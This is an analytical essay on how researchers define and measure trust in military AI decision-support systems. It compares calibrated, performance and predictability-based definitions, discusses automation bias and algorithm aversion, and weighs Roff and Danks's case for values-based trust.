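# Measuring Trust in Military AI: Calibrated, Performance and Predictability-Based Definitions

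## What researchers measure when they measure trust in military AI

Trust in military AI is the attitude that soldiers, analysts and commanders hold towards AI systems they depend on without being sure of the outcome. Psychologists, engineers and political scientists study it because armed forces want their people to follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and trust plausibly strongly influences whether they do. Researchers cannot observe an attitude directly, so they measure something observable in its place, such as an answer on a questionnaire or whether an officer follows a recommendation. Many who study military AI have chosen to measure the belief that a system will perform as expected, which has at least five names. Researchers still disagree about whether trust involves more than this belief.

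### The systems and their users

Most of the research concerns decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a decision that a human then makes. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes six things such a system does. It takes in all kinds of data, from satellite images to logistics records and chat messages, and organises them into a continually updated body of knowledge. It uses that knowledge to generate information for each user, and it lets users build their own displays and reports. It automates some of the steps that follow a decision, such as drafting and sending the message that assigns a target to a unit. It also shares the same knowledge across units and connects to existing systems so that nobody has to enter data twice.

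Users of military AI want different things from it. An air defence operator needs to know which objects might be a threat and which friendly units could intercept them. An intelligence analyst searches imagery and reports for something worth passing on. A senior staff officer who runs artillery and missile fires for a corps wants likely threats ranked by priority, with a suggested unit to engage each. A combatant commander, who typically leads American forces across a region, may get a warning of unusual enemy behaviour and some options for deterring it. Rank probably affects what users can base their trust on, because an operator has watched the software make mistakes, while a general may know it mainly from briefings that others prepared with it.

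The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir develops and the government owns. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day) during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report an earlier, much smaller case, in which 20 people at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven for targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

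A team of 20 cannot recheck everything that 2,000 people used to check. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the faster pace leaves users with recommendations they can hardly verify themselves. Such users accept or reject the output on some other basis, possibly trust.

### Two definitions of trust

Most researchers start from a definition developed in management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting person expects the other party to do something that matters to them, and accepts this vulnerability whether or not they can monitor or control that party. An officer who tries out a targeting tool on last year's data has nothing to lose, so they are not vulnerable and do not yet trust the tool under this definition.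 Mayer and colleagues wrote about people, and they limited the definition to trustees that the trusting person perceives as having a will of their own. Researchers who apply it to software have to drop that condition or show that users perceive the software that way.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or an automated system. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) count this among the most-cited definitions of trust in AI in their review of the psychological research, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*.

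Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer's willingness is an intention in this model, while Lee and See place trust one step earlier, as an attitude. They argue that a researcher who treats trust as an intention or a behaviour will confuse it with everything else that affects what people do, including workload and confidence in their own skill. For example, an operator who trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on would be recorded as distrustful.

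Lee and See also identify three bases for trust. Performance is the automation's record, reliability and ability at the task. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is employing it as they intended. For example, an operator may trust software that finds tanks in thermal images because it found nearly all the tanks in the last exercise (performance), or because she knows that it looks for hot engines and that the tanks ahead have been running all night (process). She may also trust it because she knows the developers built it for open desert, which is where she is (purpose). A researcher who asks only about the exercise misses the other two bases, which could matter because Lee and See report that trust with a single basis can be volatile. The evidence they cite for this comes largely from relations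 between people.

### From trustworthiness to reliance

Everett and colleagues distinguish four things that people conflate in ordinary speech. Actual trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a system worth trusting, whether or not anyone notices them. Perceived trustworthiness is the user's impression of those qualities. Trust is an attitude, while trusting behaviour, or reliance, means using the system or following its advice. In the standard model, each influences the next, but Everett and colleagues call this "far from a rule".

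Suppose the brigade has software that marks suspected rocket launchers in drone video. It did well in the desert, but the brigade now moves to wooded hills. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The software has become less trustworthy, perhaps overnight, but the screen looks the same and the analyst trusts it as much as before. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that people may also distrust an AI system that performs perfectly well, because its choices look wrong to them when it acts on a wider range of information than they can see.

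Now suppose the analyst thinks the software is accurate but still does not want to depend on it, because she is wary of machines in general or because launchers in these hills stand next to villages. Everett and colleagues note that people's ratings of an AI system's ability do not perfectly match their ratings of trust in it.

Military personnel can easily end up relying on software they don't trust. If a brigade commander orders that every fire mission go through the software, a fires officer who thinks it unreliable will still use it every day. Mayer and colleagues (1995) described the civilian version of this, in which people cooperate with someone they distrust because a powerful manager backs the arrangement or because they lack alternatives. Both conditions are easy to find around Maven. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps replaced its manual process for filing situation reports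 with a Maven application, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Marines have to file reports whether or not they trust Maven, so its 100,000 users are rather poor evidence of trust, though they are good evidence of adoption.

Studies of civilians have found that people may rely on AI less or more than their reported trust suggests. Everett and colleagues cite much research in which people say they trust an AI system but then do not use it, possibly because they feel anxious or think the risk is high. They also cite a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

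### Turning an attitude into a number

An operational definition ties a concept to something a researcher can observe. For example, trust can be defined as the user's average rating of six statements about the system, or as the share of its recommendations the user accepts. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) list the main options in *Trusted Partners*, an earlier CSET study. Some researchers record brain activity or facial expressions, others watch whether people take a system's advice, and many ask people how much they trust it. Each option gives a figure that other teams can try to reproduce.

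Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A measure of trust can give the same result every time and still fail to capture trust. Everett and colleagues discuss the trust game from experimental economics, in which one player sends money to a second, who decides how much to send back. The sum sent counts as trust. Some researchers have used an AI system as the second player. Between humans the game makes sense because both players want the money. An AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, so it is unclear what the sum sent to it measures.

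The fires officer shows how much the choice of measure can affect the result. A researcher who counts the recommendations he accepts will record high trust, while one who gives him a questionnaire will record low trust. Both have measured something real about him, but it becomes a problem when both publish the result as "trust". According to the National Academies' committee, many studies concerned with system performance define or measure trust as reliance on a system or compliance with it. Studies of that kind would classify this officer as trusting the system.

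Psychologists call the use of one word for several things the jingle fallacy. "Trust" can refer to the answer to "Is the system reliable?" (perceived trustworthiness), the answer to "Do you trust the system?" (the attitude), or the act of following the system's advice, so two studies of trust may reach opposite results without contradicting each other. The jangle fallacy is the use of several words for one thing. Everett and colleagues observe that when people change their judgement after a system's recommendation, some researchers call it behavioural trust and others call it persuasion. A reader who searches for only one term will miss studies that use the other. The military literature is open to both mistakes. For instance, Konaev and colleagues define trust as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks. Lee and See would call that trust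 with a performance basis, and other writers use different labels for much the same expectation.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Armed forces care about trust in AI because misplaced trust can get people killed. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust may lead to misuse, and too little to disuse.

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when an air-defence crew sees nothing flagged on its screen and does not look for the drone. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong guidance. For example, a crew fires at a friendly aircraft because the system labelled it a missile. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator experiment that tested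 25 pilots for both errors. The pilots missed 55 per cent of the faults that the automation did not flag, such as a wrongly loaded altitude. When a false alarm indicated an engine fire, all of them shut the engine down, although the other engine readings were normal.

The 100 per cent in the second result measures reliance and only indirectly trust, since a pilot may shut down an engine because he believes the alarm, or because he doubts it but thinks a needless shutdown is safer than a possible fire. The result also comes from older automation, and Konaev and colleagues caution that it is hard to predict how far such results apply to machine learning. A more worrying pattern has appeared repeatedly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies, so a better system's remaining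 mistakes can be harder to catch.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which users reject algorithmic advice they would have done better to follow. It can persist even when users have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternatives. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. But in the work that Konaev and colleagues review, stress and multitasking make people more likely to accept a machine's output. Combat involves both high stakes and stress, so nobody can safely assume which way a given crew will err. Air-defence crews have made both mistakes in war, killing an American pilot in 2003 and shooting down a civilian airliner in 1988.

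Automation bias gets more attention than aversion. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this is because AI errors tend to look plausible and because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. For example, a strike on the wrong building leads to an inquiry, while a correct warning that a staff officer dismissed may leave no evidence except the casualties. Kahn and colleagues also point out that a user with a strong automation bias cannot be averse, but a user without the bias is not necessarily averse. The two failures are therefore not ends of one scale. Researchers have to count wrong advice accepted and right advice refused separately, because an average level of trust gives neither number.

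## One definition of trust and its five names

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, defines trust as a decision to use a technology because the user believes it will "reliably perform as expected". He teaches at the US Army War College and studies what makes senior American officers trust AI in debates about strategy and the use of force. He takes the definition from *The psychology (and economics) of trust*, a 2009 article by the psychologists Evans and Krueger. He says other scholars call the same thing calibrated trust, evaluative trust, performance trust, predictability-based trust or structured trust, and he cites one source for each name. But those sources use the names for different things, so this is not simply a jangle fallacy (different names for the same thing) that a list of synonyms could fix.

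Under this definition, trusting a technology means deciding to use it because of a belief about how it will perform. The fires officer who uses software only on his commander's orders therefore does not trust it in this sense. Lushenko acknowledges that orders complicate the matter. Senior officers may have no choice about adopting AI, he writes, though their rank gives them some say in how the military develops it and trains people on it. His definition bases trust on vulnerability and expected performance. It explicitly leaves out whether the trusted party is legitimate or behaves rightly, which he thinks may matter for trust in politics or in court.

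The word "decision" is a bit awkward because it makes reliance part of trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the relationship between the two is not linear. The National Academies' committee thinks that strict definitions, which limit the study of trust to whatever affects reliance or compliance, are holding back research on human-AI teams. Lushenko's own survey avoids the problem because it asks officers to rate their trust on a five-point scale, and nobody in it decides to use anything. He therefore measures an attitude, much like Lee and See's. The disagreement among the five names is about the other half of the definition, the belief that a system will "reliably perform as expected".

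### Where the five names come from

For "calibrated trust," Lushenko's article cites a study of intelligence work, Dorton and Harper's *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022). (The article's reference list misprints the first author as "Dotson" and the year as 2024.) Dorton and Harper used the critical incident technique, which collects accounts of particular past events instead of general opinions. Each participant described an incident in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work, and Dorton and Harper identified the factors present in each. Explainability and performance came up most often. Most incidents involved at least two factors, though, and trust often depended on how other people dealt with the AI, such as those who built it or used its output. *Trustable AI*, an early report on the research in naval intelligence published by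 the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), lists fear of losing one's job to the AI among the factors under test. That fear has little to do with doubts about performance and may even grow as the system improves.

A study of this kind can explain why trust rises and falls, but that explanation doesn't show whether trust is calibrated. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. An analyst may lose trust in a tool for good reasons and still end up trusting it too little.

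"Evaluative trust" comes from research on governments. In *The causes of perceived government trustworthiness*, Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2024) write that much of political science builds on an "evaluative" or rational model of trust, in which people judge a government by its performance. They contrast it with a "social" model, in which people respond to what they believe the authorities' motives are. "Evaluative" therefore describes how people arrive at their trust. The term is an odd one to borrow from this article for a definition that leaves out motives, because motives ranked first in most of the article's results.

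The experiments asked 11,930 people in Britain, Croatia, Spain, Argentina and France which of two invented governments they would trust more. Outside Britain, people chose self-serving governments 38 per cent of the time and governments that act in citizens' interests 57 per cent of the time. They chose incompetent governments 43 per cent of the time and competent ones 57 per cent. In Britain, corruption had the largest effect. Devine and colleagues write that competence reduces trust in a self-serving government, but their figures suggest that such a government probably still gains trust by being competent, only slightly less than others do, because competence is worth about 14 percentage points on average and its interaction with motives about three. Officers may not judge software as citizens judge governments, but the study shows that a researcher who asked only about performance would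 have missed the largest effect in four of the five countries.

Lushenko cites Kohn and colleagues (2024), *Supporting ethical decision-making for lethal autonomous weapons*, for "performance trust". Razin and Alexander (2024), two specialists in American defence testing, define the term in *Developing AI Trust* as the expectation that the trustee is competent to do what the trusting person wants done. They distinguish it from structural trust, the expectation that the trustee will keep to the norms, morals and laws that the person values, and affective trust, the expectation that it supports the person's goal or their general well-being. Performance trust is only one part of trust, and a person can have plenty of it without the rest. For example, an analyst may think that a targeting system is excellent at finding rocket launchers but would recommend a strike on one parked beside a school.

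Heather Roff and David Danks's 2018 article on autonomous weapons, *"Trust but Verify"*, gave the name "predictability-based trust" to trust that rests on consistent and reliable behaviour. It distinguishes this from interpersonal trust, which rests on understanding the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions. The slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* call the two "thin" and "thick" trust. A soldier with thin trust knows what the trustee will do only in contexts she already knows, while thick trust also helps her in new contexts because she knows why the trustee acts as it does. Soldiers need only thin trust in rifles and trucks, but must have thick trust in one another. Roff and Danks draw the distinction to argue that predictability is not enough for autonomous weapons, so they would be unlikely to accept "predictability-based trust" as a name for trust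 in general.

"Structured trust" is the hardest of the five names to explain. Lushenko attributes it to Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*. The paper's abstract is about overreliance and calls for "effective trust calibration", but it doesn't use the word "structured". *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), an earlier abstract by the same three researchers, explains the experiment, a version of the trust game with an adviser added. The first player either keeps her money or passes all of it to the second player. The sum triples on the way, and the second player either keeps everything or returns half. A player who starts with 10 euros ends up with 15 if the second player shares, nothing if he doesn't, and 10 if she never passes the money on. On average, passing it on pays only if the chance that he shares is better than two in three. She can judge that chance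 from his record in earlier rounds. In one round she also gets advice, which she is told comes from an expert or from an AI.

Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI made people rely on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment, often to their own and others' detriment. The effect may not be robust. In a bachelor's thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, Voorter (2026) reports a simplified version of the experiment with 71 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They followed advice about equally often whether it seemed to come from ChatGPT or from another participant. A small student project with a cruder design can't overturn the original result, but it is a reason to want a proper replication. Klingbeil and colleagues measured whether people follow advice, and their main finding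 is about people who follow it when they shouldn't, so their experiment is a strange source for a name that is supposed to mean the same as calibrated trust.

"Structured trust" is also easy to confuse with Razin and Alexander's "structural trust", which concerns morals and law. Lushenko's definition deliberately leaves both out.

The table compares the five names. Its last column shows whether each name refers to a level (how much someone trusts), a content (what they expect of the trustee) or a match (whether their trust fits what the trustee can do).

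| Name | Source cited for it | What people trust | On what basis | Level, content or match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | Dorton and Harper | AI tools in intelligence work | Mainly explainability and performance, often with other factors | Match, in Lee and See's sense |
| Evaluative trust | Devine and colleagues | Governments | Citizens' judgement of performance | Content |
| Performance trust | Kohn and colleagues; definition from Razin and Alexander | A person or system with a task to do | Expected competence | Content, held at a higher or lower level |
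| Predictability-based trust | Roff and Danks | Equipment, and possibly autonomous weapons | Knowing what it will do in familiar contexts | Content |
| Structured trust | Klingbeil and colleagues | Advice in a money game | Knowing that an AI gave the advice | Unclear; the experiment measures reliance |

Performance trust, evaluative trust and predictability-based trust all concern what the trustee does, so it is reasonable to group them when contrasting them with trust in a friend's character. Calibrated trust does not belong in the group because it is a different kind of thing.

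### Calibrated trust needs two measurements

Suppose two analysts each expect their software to identify 90 of every 100 vehicles correctly. The first analyst's software does get about 90 right, but the second analyst has an older version that gets 60. Both have high performance trust and would give the same answer on a questionnaire, but only the first analyst's trust is calibrated. A third analyst, who also has the older version but expects 60, has low performance trust that is calibrated. A researcher can't tell from trust ratings alone whether trust is calibrated, and also has to measure the software's accuracy, preferably on the images the analysts actually see.

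The two terms also suggest different goals. An armed force can try to maximise performance trust through demonstrations and enthusiastic briefings, and measure the increase with a survey. If the software is mediocre, raising trust this way makes calibration worse. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, whereas testers should want it to match how well the system performs, and that a poor but transparent system improves calibration by lowering trust. Their example is Tesla, which in early 2022 was the company people trusted most to develop safe autonomous vehicles, although its cars accounted for 91 per cent of self-driving crashes. They concede that this share partly reflects Tesla's popularity, so it is weak evidence of how much its drivers overtrusted the cars.

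Lushenko himself gives the best argument against treating calibrated trust as a synonym for trust in his sense. He concedes that servicemembers' trust may be a "false positive", meaning that they expect AI to perform reliably and improve their decisions when it will not. He says such trust may amount to overreliance, and cites research in which teams of humans and machines did worse than the better of the two alone. Calibrated trust cannot be a false positive, because trust that exceeds what the system can do is by definition not calibrated. Trust in his sense must therefore be something else.

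He may be using "calibrated" more loosely. He also writes that a "tightly calibrated set" of considerations shapes officers' trust, where the word seems to mean finely balanced. An officer can carefully weigh accuracy, civilian risk and oversight and still overestimate the system, for example because the briefing overstated its accuracy.

### Two systems that are each right 80 times in 100

Performance and predictability are much closer to each other. Lee and See list predictability among the characteristics of performance. Still, two systems can perform equally well and differ greatly in predictability.

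Suppose two systems name the type of vehicle in drone images. Of 100 images, 80 were taken by day and 20 at night, and each system gets 80 right. System A names every vehicle correctly by day and none at night. System B makes its mistakes at random, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time, day or night. An analyst working without either system gets 70 per cent of night images right.

If she knows A's pattern, she accepts its answers by day and gives her own at night, which yields 80 correct answers by day and 14 at night, or 94 in all. She cannot tell which of B's answers to reject, so her best option is to accept them all, which yields 80. Taking over from B at night would lower the total to 78 (64 by day and 14 at night), because B is more accurate than she is at night.

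The extra 14 answers come entirely from knowing where A fails. An analyst who knew only that A is right 80 per cent of the time would follow it throughout and score 80, the same as with B. (If the question were simply whether an image contains a vehicle, she could reverse every one of A's night answers and score 100. On yes-or-no questions, a system that is always wrong in a known place is as useful there as one that is always right.)

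The advantage shrinks as the share of night images grows, but it remains even when 60 of every 100 images are taken at night. A alone would then get only 40 right, but A and the analyst together would get 82, while B would still get 80. A commander who compared the two systems by accuracy alone would rate them equal in summer and B much better in winter, and would miss that a trained analyst does better with A in both seasons.

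If a questionnaire in summer asks the analyst how many of 100 images each system will get right, she will write 80 for both. Her performance trust is the same in each and matches each system's overall record. If asked whether she can tell when each system will fail, she would give a confident yes for A and a no for B. Even calibration depends on how finely the researcher divides the data. Someone who expects A to be right 80 per cent of the time at any hour is correct on average, but expects too little of it by day, when it is always right, and far too much at night, when it is always wrong.

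The phrase "perform as expected" obscures this difference because "expected" has two meanings. It can mean that the system meets a standard, as when a commander expects a unit to arrive on time. This is performance trust. It can also mean that the system does what the user foresees, as when the same commander expects that unit to be late again. This is predictability-based trust. When A misnames a truck at midnight, it falls short of the standard but does what the analyst foresaw. Lushenko's wording allows both meanings, so if a survey question used it, each officer would have to pick one, and the researcher wouldn't know which.

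Real failures are harder to predict than A's. Analysts have to learn the pattern from experience, it may depend on several conditions at once, and a new theatre can bring failures nobody has seen before. The analyst's figure of 94 holds only while the images resemble the ones she learned from.

### Why choose this definition

A researcher who wants to study trust in military AI has to choose a definition. Razin and Alexander report more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology in the academic literature, and more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Related terms such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement", two standards from the international debate on autonomous weapons, raise similar problems. Lushenko complains that people use them interchangeably and that it is unclear how to measure either in decision-making. His definition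 of trust is partly a way to avoid that dispute.

One of his reasons for this definition is that he can measure trust so defined and test it in an experiment. That is true of the belief at the definition's centre, since a researcher can describe a system as very accurate to some officers and less accurate to others, then see whether their ratings differ. It is less clear that this favours a narrow definition over a broad one. Devine and colleagues varied a government's motives with a single line of text, and a survey of officers could vary the aims of a system's developers in the same way. Asking whether the software itself means well would be harder, but mainly because it is unclear what the question means.

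Another reason is that the definition echoes the one that the US Department of Defense adopted in its 2022 strategy for responsible AI. Sharing that vocabulary is useful because the department leads much of the international work on responsible military AI. But the department also uses "trust" far more broadly. Razin and Alexander report that the strategy's desired end state is trust among warfighters, leaders and the American public in how the department uses AI, and that its policy treats this as achieved when AI meets the department's ethical principles, which include equity and traceability as well as reliability. In 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that operators must come to trust the outputs of AI systems, commanders must come to trust the systems' legal, ethical and moral foundations, and the public must come to trust the values built into them. Lushenko's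 definition suits the operators, but the senior officers he surveyed are probably closer to the commanders.

Other defence establishments use the word just as broadly. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) describes armed forces that want their personnel to trust new systems enough to use them, the public to trust the armed forces, and allies to have confidence in one another's technology. A definition of trust based on expected performance covers the first of these but little of the others.

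Lushenko also argues that his definition reflects how trust shifts with context, agrees with earlier research on trust in new technologies, and accounts for vulnerability and expectation, which both shape public opinion on AI. These are fair points, but they could apply to many rival definitions too. Razin and Alexander define trust more broadly, as a state in which a person gives the trustee power over some of their goals, believing they could not have done better alone. They too treat vulnerability as central, and they hold that a system's trustworthiness changes with the user's goals, the operational environment and the level of risk.

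Besides the risk of false positives, he concedes two more assumptions. One is that people have the neurological pathways to trust machines as they trust humans, and he cites research suggesting that they may not. This seems to weaken his definition very little. An analyst can expect software to find tanks even if her brain handles that expectation differently from trust in a friend, and if it does, that is a reason to define trust in machines separately.

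The other assumption is more troublesome. People sometimes trust AI by proxy, because they have watched others use it. Dorton re-examined the incidents from the intelligence study to see how people other than the user affect the user's trust. A colleague's reliance on a tool can be good evidence, especially if she has used it for a year and is usually critical of tools, but it can also put pressure on others to use it. Lushenko notes that military leaders set norms that shape what their subordinates adopt, and he expects the wish to conform to have a powerful effect. A captain who uses the software because his colonel admires it has decided to use it without the belief that is meant to explain that decision. He may report high trust on a questionnaire for the same reason.

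One can defend the narrow definition by separating what trust is from what causes it. In a paper on military command, RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations of the AI's behaviour, without reference to its intentions or morality. But RUSI insists that performance and reliability alone do not secure that trust, and that armed forces also have to change their organisation, culture and leadership. On this view, fear for one's job or a colonel's enthusiasm can affect trust without being part of it. Everett and colleagues, who write that trust in AI "is not one thing", would still reject the definition because they think people's trust in AI itself involves judgements of morality as well as performance.

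### Justified confidence

Official and policy documents often use the term "justified confidence" instead, meaning confidence in a system that testing and experience support. Lushenko objects that some experts conflate this with trust, and he is right to separate the two. "Justified" refers to the evidence behind a belief, so the strength of the belief doesn't show whether it is justified. Two officers may be equally sure of a system even if one has read the test reports and the other has seen only advertising.

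Justified confidence also differs from calibrated trust, although the two usually go together. Suppose an analyst expects 80 correct answers in 100 because a salesman told her so, and the software happens to deliver 80. Her trust is calibrated, but her confidence is not justified. Confidence can also be justified but poorly calibrated. Suppose a battalion tests its software on 500 representative images and finds it right in 95 per cent of them. Overnight the contractor installs an update without telling anyone, and accuracy drops to 60 per cent. The battalion's confidence still rests on good evidence, but it is now much too high.

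Repeated testing reduces this danger. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card made for project teams at the British Ministry of Defence, says the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI requires continuous assessment throughout a system's life. The directive also requires staff who work with AI to understand its behaviour and limits.

People in different roles need different amounts of evidence. Razin and Alexander note that an operator or commander may need a different type and level of confidence to use a system than a regulator needs to approve it. Engineers who test a system during development need to see more of its algorithms than operators do. Operators mainly need to know what the system is designed to do and when they can expect it to do that.

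The word "when" matters here because accuracy can differ between day and night images. A test report that gives only the overall accuracy, 80 per cent, supports equal confidence in A and B. The analyst needs separate figures for day and night to justify overruling A after dark.

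## Whether expected performance is enough: the case for a richer account of trust

An analyst who knows that her software fails at night can overrule it then, but in a new theatre, with fog and vehicles that are new to both her and the software, she no longer knows when to step in. Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that what they call predictability-based trust is not enough, because soldiers who work with autonomous weapons will often be in this position.

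### From equipment to fellow soldiers

Predictability-based trust is enough for ordinary equipment. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) repeats one of the article's examples, a driver who trusts a car to start in the morning without knowing how it works inside. A rifle, too, works for purely mechanical reasons.

Roff and Danks go on to argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of battle. They reserve the word "autonomous" for a weapon that finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator, responds when the situation shifts, and makes plans that go beyond its immediate goal. In an interview with Increment, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will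 move through the room or whom it will treat as hostile.

Roff and Danks infer that warfighters need the interpersonal, or values-based, trust they have in one another. Training cannot cover every situation a unit will meet. A soldier who knows that her sergeant would never abandon a wounded man can predict how he will act in a village neither of them has seen.

Roff and Danks's last premise is that armed forces currently acquire, train with and deploy weapons in ways that prevent soldiers from learning why an autonomous weapon acts as it does, so warfighters cannot come to trust one. They consider three changes and suspect that all may be necessary. A specialist could work with the weapon as a handler works with a military dog. The weapon could train with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces could also develop and buy such weapons differently, so that everyone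 involved understands them and their uses. Without such changes, Roff and Danks expect that, at least for the near future, soldiers will paradoxically trust a weapon less the more autonomous it is.

The step from autonomy to unpredictability is the easiest to attack. A commander may not know which route a drone will take and still be sure that it will stay inside a ten-kilometre box, attack only tanks and land within an hour. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) notes that the law of war already requires weapons to be predictable enough for combatants to control their effects, so an extremely unpredictable weapon would be unlawful to use. Danks himself doubts that anyone in a chain of command would want one, because whoever deployed it would answer for its failures. If commanders can largely foresee the effects of any weapon they may lawfully use, predictability-based trust might be enough.

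Roff and Danks can reply that this foresight comes from tests, and that a battle will eventually produce a situation the testers never considered, such as tanks parked in a refugee camp. That seems right, but it means the strength of the argument depends on what the weapon does. The argument is strong for a weapon that roams a city for a week and rather weak for one that guards a ship against missiles.

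It is also unclear whether values-based trust is a rival to expected performance. The soldier uses her sergeant's values to predict his conduct, so those values may just be good evidence of how he will perform. Lushenko, who defines trust by expected performance, could accept this and add only that a track record is poor evidence in new situations. To answer him, Roff and Danks would have to show that a person's reasons matter to trust even when they don't help predict what he will do. Suppose the sergeant stays with the wounded only because the colonel is watching. His soldiers would surely trust him less, but partly because they expect him to run when the colonel leaves.

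### What a handler learns

Wood, who develops the proposal for handlers in detail, thinks that trust comes more from familiarity than from transparency. He points out that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Handlers of an AI system would therefore take part in its training, where they would see its data and its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field they would decide whether to release it and would bear responsibility for the outcome, as a dog handler does after taking off the dog's muzzle. Afterwards they would help technicians find out what went wrong.

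Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A dog may bite the wrong person out of fear, while an AI system may err because an enemy has poisoned its training data, and a networked system can spread one mistake across many weapons. He also worries that soldiers may become attached to their machines. Bomb-disposal soldiers have wept over a broken robot, and one ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve his, even though armed forces buy such robots partly to spare soldiers those risks.

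Researchers could test the central claim quite easily by letting one group of soldiers take part in a system's training, giving a second group only the finished product, and comparing how well each group predicts the system's mistakes. If Wood is right, the handlers who took part in training will do better. But they will have learned much the same kind of thing as the analyst who knows that her software fails at night, and Wood accepts that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in a novel environment. The handlers' predictability-based trust would be better founded, which is worth having, but Roff and Danks say something else is needed in new situations.

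### Software that a human can check

Roff and Danks wrote about weapons that attack without an operator. With decision-support software, a human carries out the attack and needs little trust of either kind if she can check the software's output. For example, an analyst who doubts that an object labeled as a truck is one can zoom in on the image.

In *Trust in AI*, a paper on military command from the think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) think that this distinction offers false reassurance. Algorithms that mine and sort data determine what a commander sees, and may not show what they left out. Balis and O'Neill ask whether a human who orders a strike on that basis exercises more agency than one who lets a machine carry it out. Danks, too, expects AI in battle planning and intelligence to change war far more than "legions of killer robots" would.

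In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs the Strategic Research and Assessment Department at the US Army War College, divides AI outputs by whether anyone can verify them. When software labels a vehicle, operators can in principle check the label and retrain the model if it is wrong. When software proposes a plan or assesses what the enemy intends, nobody can know in advance whether it is right. People may still disagree afterwards, because a plan that failed may have been the best one available and one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. Borrowing terms from John Kay and Mervyn King, Pfaff calls the first kind of problem a "puzzle", which has a right answer that more data can help to find, and the second a "mystery", which has no objectively correct solution.

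For mysteries, Pfaff wants commanders to ask whether the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures suits its environment, rather than whether the model is reliable. He calls this suitability cognitive fit. Representational fit means that the arrangement picks up relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, without demanding too much effort. Inferential fit means that it produces plausible explanations suited to the situation. Adaptive fit means that these explanations lead to timely decisions and that feedback changes how people and software interpret the situation next time. Staffs would assess all three in every planning cycle and watch for signs that their understanding no longer matches events. Trust would then resemble people's trust in their own senses, which lasts as long as acting on them works well enough. Pfaff compares this to a predator that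 has to catch only enough prey to survive.

This extends the worry about predictability to planning software without requiring the software to have values. It also faces the standard objection to richer accounts of trust, that nobody can test a system for, or train soldiers in, something nobody can measure. Fit can be partly measured. An exercise director could count the vehicles missing from the commander's picture, or secretly change the enemy's tactics halfway through and time how long the staff takes to notice. Plausibility is harder to measure because a panel of officers can rate a wrong explanation highly. Pfaff's commentary sets no scores or thresholds, so it gives staff officers no way to settle a disagreement about whether their system has drifted.

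Pfaff's category of mysteries may also be smaller than it looks. If software gives a 70 per cent chance that an enemy brigade will cross a river by Friday, anyone can check on Saturday whether the brigade crossed. One such forecast proves little, but a few hundred make a useful record of the software's accuracy. Plans are a better example of a mystery, since nobody sees how the rejected plan would have gone.

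### Whether a machine can have values

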